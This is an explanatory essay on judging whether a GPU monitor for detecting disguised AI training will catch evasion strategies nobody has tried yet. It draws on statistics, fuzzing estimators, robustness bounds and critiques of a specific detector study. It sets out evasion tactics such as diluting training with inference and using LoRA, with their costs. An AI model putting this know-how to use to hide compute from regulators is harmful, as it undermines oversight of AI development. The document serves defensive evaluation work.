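An adaptive test shows what a few attackers achieved with a fixed budget, but a regulator deciding whether to rely on a GPU monitor wants to know how well the monitor will work against disguises nobody has invented yet. No experiment can include those disguises, so any claim about them is an extrapolation from ones people have tried.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

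Developers often say that a detector generalises to unseen attacks. This can mean at least four things.

| The detector catches | Evidence needed | Evidence in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of strategies it trained on | Separate runs of the same strategies, ideally on other machines | 100% for every family |
| Strategies on the developer's list that it didn't train on | A leave-one-strategy-out test | 42.6% to 100%, depending on the family |
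| Strategies that other people will invent | Evasions by people outside the team, built without the developer's help after the detector was final, in enough families to give a useful interval | None from outside the team |
| Evasions by an attacker who adapts to it | Fresh attacks on the final detector, with a stated budget | None for the final detector |

The last two claims are separate because someone without access to the detector can invent a new evasion strategy, while an attacker with access may only need to adjust an old one.

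In the running case, the closest evidence for the third claim comes from testing each round's detector on the next round's evasions. The results ranged from 6% for one white-box strategy to 100% for several others. But the same team built both the evasions and the detectors, so even these results may not show what outsiders would come up with.

### Counting families instead of runs

In an estimate of how well the detector handles new strategies, each family counts as one test, however many runs it contains. Recording the white-box LoRA family a thousand more times would only improve the estimate for that family. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 421 disguised runs. Treating these as independent tests would put the margin of error for a 92% detection rate below three percentage points, which would understate the uncertainty about new strategies.

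If each family counts as one observation, the sample size is 20. Rahman and Tajdari highlight families with a held-out detection rate below 90%, and five families are "weak" in this sense. The table shows what such counts imply about the share of weak families in general. Its figures are calculations and don't come from the study.

| Families tested | Weak families found | 95% limits on the share that are weak |
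|---|---|---|
| 20 (all) | 5 | 9% to 49% |
| 18 (no white-box) | 3 | 4% to 41% |
| 20 | 0 | At most 14% |
| 4 | 0 | At most 53% |
| 59 | 0 | At most 5% |
| 299 | 0 | At most 1% |

The first two rows use the standard exact interval for a proportion. The other rows use the probability that a sample of *n* families would contain no weak ones if a share *w* of all families were weak. That probability is (1 − *w*)^*n*, and the limit is the value of *w* that makes it 5%. For four families, the limit is about 0.53, because (1 − 0.53)^4 is about 0.05, so a perfect score on four families is compatible with half of all families being weak.

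The mean across the 20 families, 92.2%, is also uncertain. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%, but this is only a rough guide because the formula works poorly on such lopsided scores.

The developer should choose the cut-off for "weak" before seeing the scores. With a cut-off of 80%, only two of the 20 families would be weak, and the interval would be 1% to 32%.

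All these intervals are valid only if future strategies resemble a random draw from the same source as the 20 on the list. This is doubtful because the families came from one team's ideas for beating particular earlier detectors, so the list isn't a random sample. More importantly, an evader doesn't choose strategies at random. If only 9% of strategies are weak points, the lower end of the first interval, an evader who can privately test ten independent ideas and use the best one would still find a weak point about 61% of the time.

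The folds aren't independent. Each trains on 19 of the 20 families, and any two folds have 18 of those in common, so a feature that happens to suit this catalogue can raise all 20 scores. Several families also share a method, such as mixing inference into training. If the 20 families carried only as much information as ten independent ones, then even after finding no weak families, up to 26% of families could still be weak, instead of 14%.

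### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species in a forest they have yet to catch. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and the path it takes through the software's code corresponds to the animal's species.

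The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next input belongs to a new species is

(number of species seen exactly once) ÷ (number of inputs so far)

The reasoning is that species seen only once are the best guide to those not yet seen. If almost everything in the sample is a repeat, the next draw will probably be one too.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was below one in a million.

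A related formula, the Chao1 estimator, estimates the total number of species. It adds the following to the number already found, where *f*₁ is the number of species seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice:

*f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice. The formula adds about 1,430, for an estimated total of roughly 6,370. After a week the estimated total was 5,408, so the earlier estimate was about 18% too high if the later estimate is right.

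A developer might be able to estimate undiscovered evasion strategies in this way. Suppose a company pays outsiders for evasions of its detector and receives 200 that work, from people who didn't consult each other. If 12 strategies appear only once among them, the Good-Turing estimate is that 12 ÷ 200, or about 6%, of further successful evasions would use a strategy the company doesn't know.

The margin of error can be very large in a sample of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz for *N* independent draws. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within

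1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ *N*)

of the true probability. For 200 reports this comes to 36 percentage points. For 20 it exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee is empty, and getting it down to ten points would take about 2,600 reports. The guarantee holds for any mixture of strategies, however awkward, so the actual error would often be smaller.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one strategy. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same calculation for rubric items and other short texts, grouped by how many words they share. When the groups were narrow, nearly every text counted as its own species, and the estimated chance of finding a new one stayed near 100%. Evasion strategies have the same problem, because two engineers may disagree about whether a disguise is new. Biologists also disagree about species, and Böhme cites a study in which even experts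 correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee only 60% of the time.

A more basic problem is that the method assumes the probability of finding each species stays the same during sampling. People searching for evasions learn from their successes, as do many fuzzers, so these probabilities change. In Böhme's example, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, but the fuzzer then suddenly found many more and eventually passed 5,000. An estimate of the total made at the plateau would have been much too low.

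In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators put the remaining risk substantially too low for fuzzers that learn from feedback. An engineer who trusted these estimators might stop testing even though reaching the acceptable risk would take orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and colleagues proposed new estimators to correct the bias. In more recent work, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still describe this bias as an obstacle to estimating how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

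Hardening a classifier makes undiscovered evasions even more difficult to estimate, because it changes which strategies work. Evaders will drop the ones that stop working and look for others, so counts collected before hardening are of little use for predicting what will turn up afterwards.

Böhme states that the framework doesn't apply to tools designed to produce something new with every input. Much the same applies to a research team building a catalogue, since it has no reason to invent the same family twice. In the running case, treating each family as one observation gives an estimate of 20 ÷ 20, or 100%. Ten families have only one variant, so treating each of the 51 variants as an observation gives 10 ÷ 51, or about 20%. Neither number is a meaningful estimate, because Rahman and Tajdari decided how many variants to build.

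The method is therefore best reserved for large collections of evasions from people working independently, all aimed at the same version of the detector. Even then, it can extrapolate only a short way beyond the sample. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a standard estimator of how many new species further sampling will find can become unstable once the extra sample is larger than the original.

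### A bound on unforeseen attacks

Theory might offer a guarantee about untried attacks, which samples can't. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) proved a bound for a classifier trained against a known set of permitted changes, *S*. The bound limits how much worse the classifier can do when the attacker uses a larger set, *T*, that contains all of *S*.

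They split the classifier into a part *h* that turns an input into features and a part *g* that turns features into a decision. The *variation* of *h* over *T* measures how far an attacker can push the features:

V(*h*, *T*) = E [ max over *x*₁ and *x*₂ in *T*(*x*) of the distance between *h*(*x*₁) and *h*(*x*₂) ]

Here *T*(*x*) is the set of all the versions of input *x* that the attacker could produce, and E is the average over inputs. The bound is then

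(average worst-case loss under *T*) − (average worst-case loss under *S*) ≤ ρ × σ × V(*h*, *T*)

The Lipschitz constant σ limits how quickly the decision part's output can change as the features change, and the Lipschitz constant ρ limits how quickly the loss can change as that output changes. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, ρ is 1 and σ is 2. If the variation is 0.05, the unforeseen attack can add at most 0.1 to the loss. If the variation is 0.6, the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because the loss can never rise by more than 1.

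Nobody can calculate the variation over *T* without knowing what *T* contains. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an *expansion function*, a rule that converts the variation over the known attacks into a limit on the variation over the unknown ones. They prove that such a rule exists for linear feature extractors (with a technical condition) when the attacks are limited changes to an image's pixels. They also note that no such rule exists if the developer trained against no attack, because the variation over *S* is then zero whatever the classifier does and gives no limit on the variation over *T*.

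The theory led to a practical training method, which penalises variation over the known attacks. Dai and colleagues tested it on several image classifiers. One was trained against small changes to each pixel, then tested against an attacker who could choose the best of several attack types, most of them missing from training. It classified 2.5% of attacked images correctly without the penalty and 12.6% with it, but the penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%. They warn that the bound can be quite loose and may predict the actual loss poorly. They also don't know whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general.

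A GPU monitor's developer could treat the random forest's estimated probability that a workload is training as the feature. The bound would then require knowing how far an undiscovered disguise can lower that probability, which is what the developer wants to find out. The developer would need an expansion function to infer this from the known disguises. If those barely change the probability and a new one changes it a lot, no useful expansion function exists.

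### When a claim implies too much

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to identify implausibly strong detection claims. The paper concerns classifiers that can reject an image if it appears to have been altered. Such a classifier is robust on an image, up to a distance ε, if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within ε of it.

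Tramèr proves that anyone with this system could build an ordinary classifier, with no option to refuse, that is equally robust up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker has altered an image by at most ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

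The search must succeed, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the system accepts the original. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is within ε of the original. The system is robust at that distance, so the label it gives the found image is correct. The search would take an impractical amount of computing, but building the new classifier needs no more training data.

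This matters because researchers have worked on robust classification for years and know roughly what is achievable. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr surveyed, 12 came with claims that implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One implied a classifier that was 75% accurate under attacks for which the best existing figure was 30%. Tramèr allows that some of these claims could be true, since unlimited computing might conceivably make robust classification easier. But later attacks had already broken several of the detectors. The claims were inflated mainly because most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks and concluded that their detectors resisted all attacks.

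The proof requires a true measure of distance, in which going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B, and it concerns the worst attack within a given distance. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of stickers placed on an image, their size in pixels, isn't a true distance in this sense. Nobody has shown that any measure of how heavily a training run is disguised is one either. The theorem therefore can't provide a figure for a GPU monitor, but a developer can still use its approach by asking what else would have to be true if a claim were correct, and then checking whether that is plausible.

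### Does training leave a trace that no disguise can remove?

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect detection to keep working against new strategies. Training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and no disguise removes that requirement. They expect energy-based features to become more important as evaders learn to defeat other features.

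The premise is sound for ordinary training, but reliable detection depends on three further conditions, any of which can fail. The monitor has to measure the extra energy, honest work must not produce the same readings, and the classifier has to use the difference.

Dilution targets the first two. Rahman and Tajdari tested mixtures with 2, 5, 10 and 20 times as much inference as training. The figures in the table are calculated, not measured, on the assumption that these ratios refer to tokens and that the chip always works at the same speed.

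| Inference tokens per training token | Extra computation compared with inference alone | Time to finish the training, compared with no dilution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 1 × |
| 2 | 67% | 1.7 × |
| 5 | 33% | 2.7 × |
| 10 | 18% | 4.3 × |
| 20 | 10% | 7.7 × |

If the job processes 20 inference tokens for every training token, it uses only about 10% more computation than honest inference on the same text. A monitor that can't count tokens can't directly distinguish this from a slightly busier server. Inference also varies a lot on its own. In Rahman and Tajdari's measurements, the stage in which a language model reads its prompt had almost exactly the same ratio of computation to memory traffic as training.

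LoRA also weakens the premise. The original weights stay fixed, so training can skip most of the work of calculating changes to them, and the compute needed falls from about three times that of inference towards twice. This fits the low held-out score of the white-box LoRA family.

The third step is also doubtful, because the stage of the proposed detector that separates training from inference ignores absolute power levels and relies on the shape and rhythm of the readings. An evader has to use the energy, but might be able to change the rhythm of the readings.

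Image researchers have faced a similar problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods of detecting altered images and concluded that such images do not necessarily have the properties once thought intrinsic to them.

The energy argument does provide a lower limit on the evader's costs. Someone with no use for the inference would need 7.7 times as much chip time to train at the highest dilution. A run that would normally occupy 10,000 GPUs for 100 days would need about 77,000 GPUs to finish in the same time. Rahman and Tajdari judge this kind of disguise uneconomic at the largest scale, though they give no cost figures. That may well be true for most evaders, but a company with many customers has to run a lot of inference anyway. If it had enough spare capacity, it could mix training into that work without paying for inference it didn't need.

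A regulator could apply the argument more directly by independently counting the tokens a data centre serves. Any computation well beyond what those tokens require would then need an explanation. This would check the whole facility's accounts without depending on recognising the disguise.

### Three claims, reworded

Rahman and Tajdari's paper contains three claims about new attacks that go beyond their evidence, to different degrees. Each can be reworded to fit.

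#### 95.2% on unseen strategies

They report a mean accuracy of 95.2% on unseen strategies, leaving out the white-box ones. The figure is correct for their list. The word "unseen" is the problem, because a reader could take it to cover strategies that other people will invent. "Accuracy" also suggests that the tests included benign runs, which they didn't. A version that fits the evidence would be:

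We tested the detector on 18 families of evasion strategies that we designed, none of them white-box, each time leaving the tested family out of its training. It caught 95.2% of examples on average. Results for individual families ranged from 59.1% to 100%, with three below 90%. We made these evasions before training the final detector, and we did not measure false alarms in this test.

If the paper also gave an interval for the mean, it would be roughly 90% to 100%, with a warning that this assumes future families will resemble the 18.

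#### Near-complete detection on multi-GPU machines

The paper concludes that defenders have a structural advantage and that the detector correctly classifies 98–100% of unforeseen workloads on multi-GPU datacentre machines. The figures in the results table are slightly higher, at 99.6–100%, but they cover four families with six variants between them, all based on online learning or dilution. None was white-box, and the unhardened detector already caught at least 99% of examples from two of the four families.

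The proposed explanation is plausible but indirect. Rahman and Tajdari say that the detector learned to recognise the traffic between GPUs that training produces. That traffic travels over NVLink, a direct connection between the chips, and none of the detector's nine readings measures it. Elsewhere they list NVLink throughput among the extra signals that a future monitor could use. If the detector does recognise this traffic, it must be through side effects on readings such as power and processor activity, and an evader might be able to alter those. A more careful claim would be:

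> The detector caught at least 99.6% of examples from each of four held-out families on single machines with up to eight GPUs. We tested no white-box attacks on multi-GPU training and no training spread over several machines. Four families are too few to show that multi-GPU training is hard to disguise in general.

#### White-box attacks weaken after hardening

The third claim is that white-box attacks become much less effective once a detector has learned a few of them. The published results give no starting point for either white-box family, and the final detector faced only replayed evasions. The evidence supports something narrower:

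We retrained the detector twice, each time with new features, new benign data and one of our two white-box families. It caught 87.4% of examples from the family left out of training in one case and 42.6% in the other. We don't know how much of this result is due to training on white-box attacks rather than the new features or benign data. We had designed both families against the previous detector, so we also don't know how well the new one would resist an attacker who had access to it.

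These versions are longer and less impressive, but a regulator could still conclude from them that the detector handles many evasion strategies well and that white-box LoRA is the first thing to work on.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge most claims about a detector if the developer's report includes the following:

- which of the four claims the developer is making, and for which kind of evader
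- what the evader may know, change and spend, and which plausible abilities the tests left out
- who designed the evasion strategies, and which version of the detector they had access to
- how many families and variants there are, and the rule for grouping them
- what each fold trained on, and when the developer fixed the features, settings and threshold
- the detection rate for every family and variant, with the number of independent runs behind it
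- the false positive rate in each fold, where the benign examples came from, and the precision to expect when targets are rare
- the number of weak families, the cut-off chosen in advance, and an interval that treats families as the unit
- for each attack, whether the attacker replayed it or made it against the final detector, with the number of attempts and how often the detector flagged them
- what each disguise costs the evader, and whether the disguised activity still achieved its purpose
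- everything that changed between two versions of the detector, if the report credits hardening with an improvement
- the hardware, software and scale that the tests covered
- for a system that can refuse to answer, the combined error rate that Tramèr asks for, which counts mistakes and rejections on unaltered inputs as well as missed attacks
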